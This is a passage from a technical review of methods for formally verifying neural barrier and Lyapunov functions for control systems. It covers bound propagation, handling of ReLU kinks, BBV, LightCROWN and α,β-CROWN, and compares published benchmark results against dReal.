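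The method starts with many simplices in high dimensions, because the standard way to divide an n-dimensional box produces n! of them, which is 2 in the plane, 24 in four dimensions and 720 in six. Simplices also save little computation when checking a linear function, since its minimum on a box has a closed form that needs only n terms. They may follow the shape of the problem better, but Vertovec and colleagues give no results for the same method with boxes, so their experiments don't show how much the simplices help.

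The program collects simplices that still need a check of the inequality and computes their bounds together on a graphics processor.

### Finding counterexamples

When the surrogate fails, either the bounds are too loose or h violates the condition. Vertovec and colleagues look for violations with a second surrogate that uses the opposite bound for every term. If an upper bound on the left side of the inequality is negative at a state with h ≥ 0, no permitted control satisfies the condition there. An unsafe state with h ≥ 0 is also a violation. The program tests the first surrogate, then the second, and splits the simplex only if both are inconclusive.

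This direction needs a bound on the control term that holds for every control, because a counterexample requires ruling out all controls, while a proof requires finding only one that works. With v in [−2, 1] and u in [−1, 1], the term can be as large as 2, when v = −2 and u = −1.

Suppose the control in the example were much weaker, with u between −0.1 and 0.1. At x = 1/2, the best choice is u = −0.1, and the left side of the condition is

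−0.786 · (0.25 − 0.1) + 0.038 = −0.08.

Since h is 0.038 there, x = 1/2 is a counterexample. We can find it without bounds by evaluating the condition at the corner that the first split creates. Direct evaluation at a corner finds every violation that the second surrogate finds there, because a negative upper bound implies a negative value. The surrogate is more useful when it is negative at all corners and h is non-negative throughout the simplex. Then every state in it is a counterexample, and a training procedure can draw as many new samples from it as it needs.

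A counterexample with h > 0 does not prove that the set is unsafe, because the inequality there limits how fast h may fall, and a larger α would relax that limit. At h = 0 the term α h vanishes, so changing α cannot remove a violation. In that case h falls below zero under every permitted control, and the system leaves the set.

### Why the boundary needs the most splitting

In the two-dimensional Darboux benchmark, Vertovec and colleagues found that the mesh became finest where h or the value of the inequality was close to zero. Large simplices were enough elsewhere.

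The term α h accounts for much of this. Far outside the set, h is clearly negative, so the verifier can skip the region even with a loose upper bound on h. Deep inside the set, α h is large and positive and can make up for loose bounds on the other terms. A region that crosses the zero level lies partly inside the set, so the verifier can't skip it. On the part outside, α h is negative, so the best control must make h rise for the inequality to hold. On [1/2, 3/4], for example, h falls to −0.135 at the right end, and the surrogate passes by only 0.09.

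The mesh has to be finer when the true condition holds by a smaller margin. For smooth networks and smooth dynamics, the error of the linear bounds shrinks roughly with the square of a region's width, so a margin one quarter the size requires regions about half as wide. The zero level of h usually has one dimension fewer than the state space, so halving the width of the simplices along it multiplies their number by about 2 in two dimensions and by about 8 in four dimensions.

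If the margin is zero somewhere, the splitting may never end. The margin is zero, for example, when the best control at some boundary state can at best hold h constant. Training can help avoid such cases. Vertovec and colleagues first train the network to separate safe from unsafe states, with a margin on each side, and then add a penalty for violating the inequality. The penalty is a smooth version of the ReLU that never reaches zero, so it keeps pushing the inequality's value upward after the inequality holds.

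### The experiments

Vertovec and colleagues tested six systems, all with tanh networks, α = 1 and equal McCormick weights. They used a desktop with an Intel i7-6700K processor and a 6 GB Nvidia GTX 1060 graphics card. For comparison, they gave the same trained networks to dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers.

dReal belongs to a family called SMT solvers, short for satisfiability modulo theories. It receives the negated condition as a formula and searches for a state that satisfies it. If it shows that no such state exists, the barrier function is valid. Otherwise it returns a small region in which the formula holds, or would hold if its terms changed by a tiny amount.

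| Benchmark | States | Controls | Hidden layers | Regions | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 0 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 0 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 | 3 | 0 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timeout |
| Darboux | 2 | 0 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | no result given |
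| Cart-Pole | 4 | 1 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no result given |

The new method certified the whole state space in all six cases. It was 383 and 312 times as fast as dReal on the two benchmarks that dReal finished.

The systems are small but not trivial. Barrier 2's dynamics contain an exponential and a squared sine. In Barrier 3, the unsafe set consists of a disc and an L-shaped block. Barrier 4 describes an aircraft that must avoid an obstacle while its heading changes with its position. Darboux is a common test of neural barrier functions because earlier work reported that a standard polynomial method finds no barrier function for it below degree six. In Cart-Pole, a force of up to 10 newtons must keep a cart carrying a pole within 2 metres of the centre of its track.

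The running time depended more on the number of regions than on the size of the network. Darboux has about 15 times as many weights as Barrier 3, and the program processed only about 63 regions per second for it, compared with about 610 for Barrier 3, but still finished in two and a half minutes. Cart-Pole has a small network, and the program processed about 1,400 regions per second, but took 36 minutes because Cart-Pole needed 850 times as many regions as Barrier 3.

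Three million regions in four dimensions is still a coarse mesh. The count includes regions that the program later split, so about 1.5 million remained at the end. A uniform grid with 16 cells along each axis, with each cell cut into 24 simplices, has about the same number. In six dimensions, a grid of that resolution would have 12 billion simplices, and checking them would take more than three months at the Cart-Pole speed. Adaptive splitting refines the mesh where the bounds are loose and may need far fewer simplices, but the experiments include no system with more than four state variables.

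The possible error in the printed control formula could affect only 2D-Control and Cart-Pole, because the other four systems have no control. Both results may still be correct, since the program may use the correct formula.

### What the comparison with dReal leaves open

The speed-up reflects a change of hardware as well as method. The new program ran thousands of bound computations on a graphics processor, while dReal runs on an ordinary processor. Li and colleagues name the limited use of graphics processors and parallel computation as a main reason why SMT solvers and similar tools scale poorly. Linear bound propagation has the advantage of being able to use such hardware, but the table doesn't show how much of the speed-up comes from this and how much from tighter bounds. Running the new method on the same processor as dReal would separate the two effects.

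The experiments also lack a comparison with another tool based on bound propagation. A comparison with α,β-CROWN, which can check the same condition, would be the natural way to test whether separate lines for the derivative, McCormick bounds and simplices bring an improvement. Zhang and colleagues object that the McCormick approach adds parameters and engineering choices, but they did not compare it experimentally with LightCROWN either. Vertovec and colleagues left out earlier verifiers for ReLU barrier functions because their own networks use tanh, so the tools would have been checking different networks.

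The safe set can also be small even when 100% of the state space is certified. A function that is negative everywhere passes every test because the set it certifies is empty. Vertovec and colleagues chose tanh because it consistently gave the largest invariant sets, but the table doesn't list their sizes. It also doesn't list how many trained networks failed verification, so we can't tell how often the training procedure produces a valid barrier function.

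## Barrier functions with ReLU or one tanh layer: three other verifiers

The tanh networks that Vertovec and colleagues verified have a gradient at every state. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its gradient is constant on each piece, which simplifies the barrier condition, but is undefined at the kinks where pieces meet. The usual theorem about barrier functions assumes a continuous gradient, so it doesn't apply to ReLU networks.

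### How a kink can break the proof

Kinks take up no volume, so it is tempting to ignore them. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example in which this leads to a false certificate. The system is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u,  dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with no limit on the control u. The barrier function is h(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which a network with four ReLU neurons can compute. The set where h ≥ 0 is a diamond with a corner at (0, 1). Wherever the gradient exists, its first entry is 1 or −1, so the control always affects h, and a strong enough control satisfies the barrier condition.

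Near the upper corner, however, the two edges need opposite controls. On the right edge the gradient is (−1, −1), and u must be about −5 or less. On the left edge it is (1, −1), and u must be about 5 or more. No u meets both conditions at the corner. Whenever x₂ exceeds 1/5 inside the diamond, dx₂/dt is positive for every u, so x₂ grows until the state leaves the set.

A more general form of Nagumo's theorem covers sets with corners. A closed set is invariant exactly when, at every boundary point, the velocity v points into the set or along its boundary. Where the boundary is smooth, this condition is ∇h · v ≥ 0. At a kink, Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues require that, for one of the adjoining pieces, the velocity keeps the state in that piece and w · v ≥ 0, where w is the piece's gradient. At the corner of the diamond, the right-hand piece needs v₁ ≥ 0 and −v₁ − v₂ ≥ 0, which conflict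 because v₂ = 5. The left-hand piece fails in the same way.

### Exact verification, piece by piece

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues turn this condition into an exact verifier. It covers the boundary with small boxes and uses interval bounds and linear relaxations to find the pieces that each box may contain. It then solves a nonlinear optimisation problem for every piece on the boundary and every intersection of those pieces. The intersections take the most computation, because n pieces that meet at a point can form 2ⁿ − 1 combinations.

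Ren, Xue and colleagues, in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2026), avoid the intersections for systems without a free control, dx/dt = f(x). They consider only pieces that contain a full stretch of boundary, and ignore those that touch it just at a corner. Under mild conditions on h, the set is invariant exactly when each of these pieces satisfies

w · f(x) ≥ 0 at all of its boundary points, including those at its edges.

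At a kink, the velocity must now satisfy the inequality for every adjoining piece. Over the whole boundary, this is equivalent to the condition of Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, although it looks stricter. Since f is continuous, an inequality that holds in the interior of a stretch of boundary also holds at its ends.

The shortcut requires the velocity to be fixed at each state. In the diamond example, where u is free, each of the four edges passes on its own with a suitable control, and the conflict appears only at the corner.

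To find the pieces, Ren and colleagues' program bisects the line between a state with positive h and one with negative h until it reaches the boundary. It then moves from piece to piece across shared faces, solving small linear programmes, until it finds no new pieces. This finds every piece if the boundary is connected. Within each piece, an optimiser searches for a boundary state with w · f(x) < 0, which would show that the barrier function is invalid. If the search fails and the dynamics are nonlinear, the program uses dReal, the solver Vertovec and colleagues used for comparison, to try to prove that no such state exists.

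Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks and settled all of them, verifying 17 and refuting 7. On the same networks, the 2023 method verified five, all for a system with two state variables. It gave no answer for 13 and ran out of memory on six. These are some of the running times:

| System | States | Hidden layers | Ren et al. | 2023 method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 32 | 3.9 s | 24 s | valid |
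| Arch3 | 2 | 96, 96 | 774 s | 1,645 s | invalid |
| Complex | 3 | 96, 96 | 19,686 s | out of memory | valid |
| Linear4d | 4 | 32 | 88 s | 1,111 s | valid |
| Linear4d | 4 | 48 | 9,993 s | out of memory | valid |
| Decay | 6 | 20 | 19,842 s | out of memory | valid |
| Decay | 6 | 12, 12 | 31,113 s | out of memory | invalid |

The time grows steeply with the size of the network. With four state variables, going from 32 to 48 neurons multiplied the time by 113. With six state variables, a network of 20 neurons took five and a half hours.

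One remedy is to train networks that have fewer pieces along the boundary. *SEEV* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding a penalty to the training objective. Its verifier also uses tight approximations of the safety condition to reduce the work for each piece.

### BBV: three separate intervals

Verifiers based on bounds don't list the pieces at all. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, present BBV, a branch-and-bound scheme for tanh networks. It divides the state space into boxes and computes three intervals for each box:

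- the value of h, using CROWN
- the gradient J, using methods such as that of Shi and colleagues
- the velocity v under a chosen control, using Taylor expansions or sampling

BBV then computes the smallest value of J · v + αh when the three quantities vary independently within their intervals. If this value is non-negative, the box passes; otherwise, BBV splits it. The method is sound only if each interval contains all the true values, which sampling can't guarantee.

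Treating the three quantities as independent can make the bound much looser. Let h(x) = 1 − x, dx/dt = 0.9 − x and α = 1, for x between 0 and 0.9. The left side of the barrier condition is

−(0.9 − x) + (1 − x) = 0.1

at every state. On a box of width w, the intervals give 0.1 − w, because they combine the value of the first term at one end with the value of the second at the other. The boxes must therefore be no wider than 0.1, even though the condition holds everywhere with the same margin.

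Wang and colleagues run BBV during training. Every 20 epochs, the verifier splits failing boxes down to a minimum size of 0.005, then uses the centres of the boxes that still fail as new training points. Some of these points may satisfy the condition, because loose bounds can make a box fail, but they focus training on regions where the proof is difficult.

For an inverted pendulum and a network with 36 hidden neurons, training with BBV produced a verified barrier function after 240 epochs and 1,214 seconds. With an SMT solver instead, training ended after 5,312 seconds without a verified network. A round of verification took about the same time with both, 16.2 seconds for BBV and 14.7 for the solver. But the solver returned only a few counterexamples per round and took 1.34 seconds for each, while BBV took 0.004 seconds for each new training point.

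Wang and colleagues also trained a network with two layers of 256 neurons for a robot with four state variables, and used it as a safety filter while the robot learned to reach a goal. The robot hit no obstacles with the filter, compared with collisions on several training runs without it, but it finished with a lower reward. They give verification results only for the pendulum.

### Hu et al.: keeping the state in the bound

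Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*, avoid part of this loss for ReLU networks. The derivative of an unstable ReLU can be anything from 0 to 1, so each entry of the gradient gets a constant range [a, b]. The matching component of the velocity, F(x), remains a function of the state. The smallest value of their product is then

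a · ReLU(F(x)) − b · ReLU(−F(x)).

If F is not linear, the method replaces it with linear bounds from a Taylor expansion. The sum of these terms and αh(x) is a ReLU network, which CROWN can bound as a whole. In the example above, a and b are both −1 and F(x) = 0.9 − x is never negative, so the method gets the exact value of 0.1 with a single box.

Hu and colleagues fix one control for each box and choose a new one after every split. They tested their method on networks with hidden layers of 16, 64 and 16 neurons. The table gives the percentage of boxes along the boundary that each method verified, with BBV first and their method second. Adversarial training uses the worst states near each sample.

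| System | Regular, α = 0.1 | Regular, α = 1 | Adversarial, α = 0.1 | Adversarial, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, 3 states | 61.7 / 70.0 | 44.8 / 70.6 | 75.0 / 77.8 | 69.5 / 73.2 |
| Point robot, 4 states | 38.4 / 40.4 | 31.7 / 39.1 | 39.1 / 40.4 | 33.7 / 38.5 |
| Planar quadrotor, 6 states | 31.4 / 35.4 | 29.0 / 34.1 | 35.2 / 35.9 | 31.3 / 47.5 |

The term αh is zero on the boundary, but the boxes extend beyond it, where h is negative. BBV uses the lowest value of h in each box, so its rates fall as α grows. The new method keeps h as a function of the state and is less sensitive to α.

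A rate below 100% is not a safety proof, because the system might leave through an unverified box. Part of the shortfall comes from the limit on splitting. When Hu and colleagues removed the limit for the Dubins car, with regular training and α = 0.1, both methods verified every box. The new method was faster on the small network, but BBV was sometimes faster on the largest one because intervals take less time to compute for each box.

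Ren and colleagues object that this approach treats the ReLU's derivative as a step function. They explain in the extended version of their paper that assigning a value to the derivative at zero doesn't make it continuous, so the theorem for smooth barrier functions still doesn't apply.

The bounds can still be sound. If a kink runs through a box, the slope range from 0 to 1 covers the gradients on both sides and everything in between, and a single control has to work for all of them. No control does at the corner of the diamond, so the verifier rejects the set. But soundness requires the verifier to treat a neuron as unstable even if its input range only touches zero. Suppose a grid line runs exactly along x₁ = 0, and the verifier treats the neurons that depend on x₁ as stable on each side. With controls from −10 to 10, every box on the right then passes with u = −10 and every box on the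 left with u = 10, so the verifier would wrongly certify the diamond. A trained network's kinks are unlikely to line up exactly with the grid.

### Checking only the boundary

Hu and colleagues test only boxes on the set's boundary, because a state can leave the set only by crossing the boundary. This saves work but proves less than BBV's check of the whole admissible region. It proves that the set is invariant, but a safety filter with a given α may still have no permitted control at some states inside the set.

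The verifier must also find the whole boundary. LightCROWN, the tanh verifier of Zhang and colleagues, evaluates h at the corners of each grid cell and keeps the cells where both signs occur. They assume that h is "approximately monotonic" within small cells. When this assumption fails, the test can miss part of the boundary. For example, the function

h(x) = tanh(10(x − 0.4)) − tanh(10(x − 0.6)) − 1

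needs only two tanh neurons. It is positive between about 0.4 and 0.6 and negative at 0 and 1. If a cell runs from 0 to 1, both corners are negative, and the verifier discards the cell along with the two boundary points inside it. A "safe" result would then say nothing about these points.

The danger grows with cell size. LightCROWN's experiments use 600 cells per dimension for a pendulum but only six for a quadrotor, so a quadrotor cell spans a sixth of the range of every state variable. A sound test would discard a cell only if certified bounds on h exclude zero. CROWN can compute these bounds, but the test would then keep some cells that contain no boundary.

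Hu and colleagues may have used the same corner test. They write only that a grid search finds all boxes containing zeros of the barrier function, and their theorem assumes that these boxes cover the whole boundary. Zhang and colleagues adapted Hu and colleagues' code and describe the corner test as Hu and colleagues' procedure, so both probably have the same gap.

### LightCROWN: exact ranges for the derivative of tanh

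LightCROWN uses the exact range of each neuron's derivative in the interval backward pass. The CROWN baseline first bounds the activation with lines and then infers a range for the derivative from those bounds. This range can be much wider than the exact one. For a neuron with input between −1 and 2, the lines from the original CROWN paper allow tanh to be anywhere from −0.782 to 1.687. The identity tanh′ = 1 − tanh² then gives a range of −1.85 to 1 for the derivative, while the exact range is 0.071 to 1.

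LightCROWN's bounds on the dynamics are sound but looser than necessary. It expands the dynamics around the centre of each box, so the error term needs only half the box's diagonal, but the printed term uses the full diagonal. Since the term is quadratic, this makes it four times larger than necessary.

All the networks in the experiments have a single hidden layer, with 6 neurons for the pendulum, 64 for the Dubins car and 8 for the quadrotor in the main comparison. The neurons' input ranges are therefore exact, and the gradient contains no products of derivatives. The experiments don't test the method on deeper networks, which have neither advantage.

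The table gives the percentage of boundary boxes verified.

| System | α | CROWN, regular | BBV, regular | LightCROWN, regular | CROWN, adversarial | BBV, adversarial | LightCROWN, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | 0 | 83.4 | 84.1 | 86.0 | 75.6 | 75.7 | 90.5 |
| Dubins car | 0.1 | 50.5 | 50.7 | 47.9 | 75.5 | 73.6 | 88.5 |
| Dubins car | 0.2 | 44.9 | 45.1 | 44.5 | 71.8 | 73.6 | 80.4 |
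| Dubins car | 0.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 67.2 | 67.4 | 80.4 |
| Quadrotor | 0 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 92.8 |
| Quadrotor | 0.1 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 87.3 |
| Quadrotor | 0.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 23.4 | 25.6 | 79.0 |
| Quadrotor | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 44.7 |

LightCROWN's advantage is large with adversarial training. On the quadrotor with α = 0, it verified 92.8% of the boxes in 903 seconds, while the CROWN baseline verified 37.5% in 1,503 seconds. With regular training and a positive α, it performed about the same as the baseline or slightly worse. For the pendulum, all three methods verified about 91% of the boxes with regular training and 99% with adversarial training. The highest rate in these comparisons is 99.3%, so none of them produced a complete safety proof, although the paper's abstract mentions success rates of up to 100%.

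### Why a tighter bound did worse

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal under regular training to the spread of the bounds. In their account, LightCROWN's bounds cluster just on the safe side of zero, while some of CROWN's are safe by a wider margin. A positive α therefore makes more boxes fail with LightCROWN than with CROWN.

This contradicts their statement that LightCROWN's derivative ranges are never looser. Narrower derivative ranges give a narrower range for every entry of the gradient, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on gradient times dynamics that is at least as high for every box and every control. If everything else is equal, LightCROWN must pass every box that CROWN passes, for any α, before and after splitting. Some other part of the computation must therefore differ.

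The bound on h is a likely cause, because α multiplies this bound and LightCROWN is never behind the baseline when α = 0. LightCROWN computes the range of h in a forward pass with intervals and treats it as a constant. If the baseline uses CROWN's tighter bound, or keeps h as a function of the state as Hu and colleagues do, it gains an advantage that grows with α. With adversarial training, LightCROWN's tighter gradient bound may outweigh that advantage.

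Another possible explanation is that the baseline bounds the gradient with linear functions of the state. These bounds can be tighter than exact ranges when terms from different neurons cancel, as they did for tanh(x) − 2·tanh(x/2). Comparing the two programs' bounds on the same boxes would show which explanation is right.

### What "UNSAFE" means

LightCROWN's algorithm returns "UNSAFE" when it still cannot verify a box after the permitted number of splits. This result shows only that the method found no proof, although Zhang and colleagues write that such a box shows where the barrier function violates the safety condition. In their own results for the adversarially trained quadrotor with α = 0, the CROWN baseline failed on 62.5% of the boxes, but LightCROWN proved that most of these satisfy the condition. Confirming a violation requires a separate test, such as the upper bounds that Vertovec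 and colleagues compute on the barrier condition.

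## Proving stability in continuous time with α,β-CROWN

A barrier function can prove that a system stays in a safe set, but not that it converges to an equilibrium. A Lyapunov function V, which decreases along the system's trajectories, can prove convergence as well. In their 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues verify a Lyapunov function for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test case. The method comes from the same group's *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025).

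The oscillator has two state variables and one control:

dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₁ + (1 − x₁²)x₂ + u, with u between −1 and 1.

The term (1 − x₁²)x₂ speeds the motion up when x₁ is small and slows it down when x₁ is large. Without control, the state therefore moves away from the equilibrium at the origin and ends up circling it. A neural network π(x) computes u, and a second network, which ends in a sigmoid, computes V.

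The controller has the form u = tanh(N(x) − N(0)), so it outputs exactly 0 at the origin. If the output there were nonzero, the origin would not be an equilibrium, and a stability proof for it would be meaningless. Li and colleagues found this error in controllers that Wang and Fazlyab had released with an earlier method. One of those controllers, for the same oscillator, gave u = −0.0633 at the origin.

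### From a level set to a box

The expression to bound is

F(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) + κV(x),

where f is the velocity under the neural controller. The Lyapunov condition requires F(x) ≤ 0. The program puts V, the controller and the dynamics into one computation graph, and JacobianOP adds the gradient.

The condition has to hold only on a set of the form V(x) ≤ c₂, but α,β-CROWN works on boxes. Requiring F ≤ 0 on a whole box around this set is usually too strict, because the box may contain states from which the system never reaches the equilibrium. Li and colleagues therefore use the fact that "if A, then B" means the same as "B, or not A". For every x in the box, the verifier must prove that

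F(x) ≤ 0 or V(x) > c₂ or V(x) < c₁.

The last alternative excludes a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. A sub-box passes if the bounds prove one of the three inequalities everywhere in it. Otherwise, the verifier splits it.

auto_LiRPA could already bound the derivatives of tanh and the sigmoid by breaking them into simpler operations, such as the square in 1 − tanh², but the result was too loose. For their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues added chords and tangents that bound the bell-shaped derivative curve directly.

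### Why the proof leaves out the equilibrium

The velocity is zero at the equilibrium, so if V is also zero there, F is exactly 0 and any overestimate of it gives a positive upper bound. For example, if dx/dt = −x, V = x² and κ = 1, then F(x) = 2x · (−x) + x² = −x², which is 0 at the equilibrium x = 0 and negative everywhere else.

On the interval [0, w], the two McCormick upper bounds on the product 2x · (−x) are 0 and 2w² − 4wx, and the chord bounds V from above by wx. Adding the chord bound to each gives F ≤ wx, which is positive at x = w, and F ≤ 2w² − 3wx, which is positive at x = 0. Every weighted average of the two is also positive at x = 0. If the verifier splits the interval, it can prove the condition on [w/2, w], but [0, w/2] poses the same problem at half the size, so the splitting never ends.

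For the sigmoid-based V, the condition fails at the origin because a sigmoid is always positive, which makes F(0) = κV(0) > 0. Dropping the κ term may not help, because the lowest point of V need not lie exactly at the equilibrium. If it doesn't, V must increase as a state moves from that lowest point toward the equilibrium.

The proof leaves out the neighbourhood V < c₁ and shows that every trajectory starting in the set V ≤ c₂ enters the smaller set V ≤ c₁ and stays there. V falls at least as fast as e^(−κt) until the trajectory enters the smaller set, so entry takes at most ln(c₂/c₁)/κ, or about 45 units of time for κ = 0.1, c₁ = 0.0106 and c₂ = 0.99.

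The state may still never converge to the equilibrium. Suppose it circles the origin at a distance r that changes according to dr/dt = r(0.01 − r²). With V = r²,

dV/dt = 2V(0.01 − V),

which is at most −0.02V whenever V ≥ 0.02. The proof succeeds with c₁ = κ = 0.02, but any state that starts away from the origin ends up circling it at a distance of 0.1. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), which uses an integer-programming solver, also leaves out a neighbourhood of the origin. It describes the result as practical stability, which is weaker than convergence to the point.

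The same example shows a small gap in the 2025 theorem, which requires only dV/dt < 0 above c₁. This condition holds for c₁ = 0.01, but V approaches 0.01 without reaching it, so the state does not enter the set in finite time, contrary to the theorem. The κ term in the tutorial's version closes this gap.

### Proving convergence to the point itself

One way to prove convergence is to divide the rate of change of V by V. For dx/dt = −x and V = x², the ratio (dV/dt)/V is −2 at every state except the origin, so the margin does not shrink near the equilibrium. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, designs the network to take advantage of this:

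H(x) = V₀(x) · e^(N(x) − N(0)).

Here V₀ is a function already known to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions near the equilibrium, such as a quadratic. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

(dH/dt)/H = (dV₀/dt)/V₀ + ∇N · f.

If the dynamics are nearly linear around a stable equilibrium, the first term stays below some negative number there. The second term tends to zero because f does. A formula can therefore prove the decrease inside a small ball, and the verifier only has to check the rest of the set. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also combines an analysis near the origin with a check elsewhere.

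Some systems converge more slowly than exponentially. For dx/dt = −x³ and V = x², the ratio is −2x², so no positive κ works near the origin. Liu handles such systems by also dividing by a power of the distance.

Liu verified two systems with two state variables each. For a model of two connected power generators, α,β-CROWN took 20 seconds on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, and dReal took 1,045 seconds with 48 parallel jobs. For a system with cubic leading terms, α,β-CROWN took 53 seconds and dReal took 346. For a system with ten state variables, Liu tested about a million random states and found no violation, but could not prove that there were none.

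### Where the set meets the edge of the box

If the set V ≤ c₂ reaches the edge of the box, a state could leave the box while V is still decreasing, and we don't know how V behaves outside it.

For example, let x₁ be the stretch of a damped spring and x₂ its rate of change:

dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₁ − 2x₂.

Both variables range from −1 to 1, and the spring snaps if it stretches beyond 1. The function V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² changes at the rate −(x₁ + x₂)² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. At the state (1, 0.5), V is 1.75 and falling, but the spring is still stretching, so it snaps. With c₂ = 2, a verifier that checked only whether V decreases would wrongly certify this state.

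Li and colleagues therefore add a second condition. At every point on the edge of the box,

f(x, π(x)) · n(x) ≤ 0 or V(x) > c₂,

where n(x) is the direction pointing straight out of the box. On each face, this direction is parallel to a coordinate axis, so the verifier only has to check the sign of one component of the velocity.

On the right edge of the spring's box, the flow points outward where x₂ > 0, and there V = 1 + x₂ + x₂² is greater than 1. The left edge mirrors the right one, and on the top and bottom edges the flow always points inward, so c₂ = 1 is allowed. The ellipse V ≤ 1 extends slightly beyond the box, but only where no state can leave. Liu instead requires the whole set V ≤ c₂ to lie strictly inside the box, which would limit c₂ to values below 0.75.

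For the Van der Pol oscillator, one training run ended with a box from −6 to 6 in x₁ and from −8.5 to 8.5 in x₂. The flow points outward on the upper half of the right edge. On the top edge, it points outward for x₁ between −1 and 0.88 even with the strongest downward control, u = −1. V has to exceed c₂ on both stretches.

### Adjusting the levels during the proof

The best values of c₁ and c₂ are not known in advance. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), which applied α,β-CROWN to discrete-time systems, suggests finding the largest workable level by bisection, running verification again for each candidate.

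Li and colleagues (2025) adjust both levels during a single run. The program searches the sub-box with the worst bound for a counterexample. If it finds one, it either raises c₁ to just above the counterexample's value of V or lowers c₂ to just below it, whichever change is smaller. Sub-boxes it has already verified remain verified, because narrowing the band between c₁ and c₂ only removes requirements. The proof fails if the two levels meet.

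### Certified regions and running times

The region of attraction is the set of states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. Li and colleagues treat the set V ≤ c₂ as an estimate of it, since the excluded neighbourhood is tiny. The table gives example verification times and the average volume of this set over five training runs. The earlier results are the best from three methods for discrete-time systems.

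| System | States | Volume, earlier | Volume, new | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | 3.94 s | 39,265 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 130.3 | 302.5 | 3.00 s | 359 s |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 487.5 | 2,946.5 | 3.64 s | 1,480 s |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 306.3 | 1,169.2 | 3.94 s | 1,709 s |
| Path tracking, large control | 2 | 24.1 | 122.0 | 3.77 s | 114 s |
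| Path tracking, small control | 2 | 14.9 | 73.8 | 3.67 s | 142 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306.1 | 76,443 s | no result |

α,β-CROWN was between 30 and 10,000 times as fast as dReal on the systems with two state variables. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the excluded set had an area of 0.015, the same as a disc of radius 0.07. The larger volumes reflect better training, since the earlier methods kept to a fixed training box.

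The time rose from four seconds with two state variables to 21 hours with four. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty in higher dimensions to loose bounds on the product of the gradient and the velocity.

For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, they could prove only that the set V ≤ 0.2 is invariant. They did this by checking that V decreases in a thin band, from V = 0.2 to V = 0.20001, which took 58 hours. This amounts to a barrier proof with h = 0.2 − V and does not show that the state converges. For the quadrotor's full region and for two other aircraft with six state variables, they relied on searches that found no counterexample.

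For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, searches often found counterexamples, although more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. A controller can therefore work well in simulation even if its Lyapunov function is invalid.

### Training networks that a verifier can certify

Training on random states works poorly in higher dimensions. The final region for the cart-pole fills less than 1% of its training box, so random samples would almost all fall outside it. Li and colleagues instead use a theorem by the mathematician Vladimir Zubov, which describes a function that is 0 at the equilibrium and rises to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. One such function is

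W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where the integral runs over the whole trajectory from x and is infinite if the system never converges. For dx/dt = −x + x³, the region of attraction is the interval from −1 to 1. With a = 1 and p = 2, the formula gives W = x²/(2 − x²). The set W ≤ 0.99 then runs from −0.997 to 0.997, which is almost the whole region.

The first stage of training fits V to W. The program samples states inside the current estimate of the region and where V is close to 1. It also enlarges the box to include the farthest states that converging trajectories reach. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the box grew from 2 × 2 to 12 × 17.

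The second stage searches for states where V fails to decrease and trains the networks to correct these failures. Both stages were necessary for the cart-pole. After the first stage alone, all simulated trajectories converged but no network passed formal verification, whereas every network passed after both stages. Networks trained without the first stage or with random samples failed even the simulation test.

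A certificate without counterexamples can still be hard to verify if the bounds on it are loose. Certified training addresses this by including the bounds in the training objective. The bounds come from ordinary matrix operations, so a program can compute how they change with each weight. For a condition g(x) > 0, the method computes a lower bound on g in each sub-box and penalises negative bounds. It also splits sub-boxes where training can't make the bound positive. Li and colleagues report that, for a planar quadrotor, a model trained this way can take a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

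### Random disturbances and second derivatives

If random noise acts on the system, V can rise by chance even when it falls on average. The model becomes a stochastic differential equation,

dX = f(X) dt + g(X) dB,

where B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, and g sets the strength of the noise. The average rate of change of V also depends on its curvature. For V = x², a random step of size s to the left or right, with equal probability, raises V by s² on average. With one state variable, the average rate is

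V′(x)f(x) + ½g(x)²V″(x).

For f = −x, g = σx and V = x², this equals (σ² − 2)x². V falls on average for σ = 1 and rises for σ = 2, even though the noise-free system is the same in both cases.

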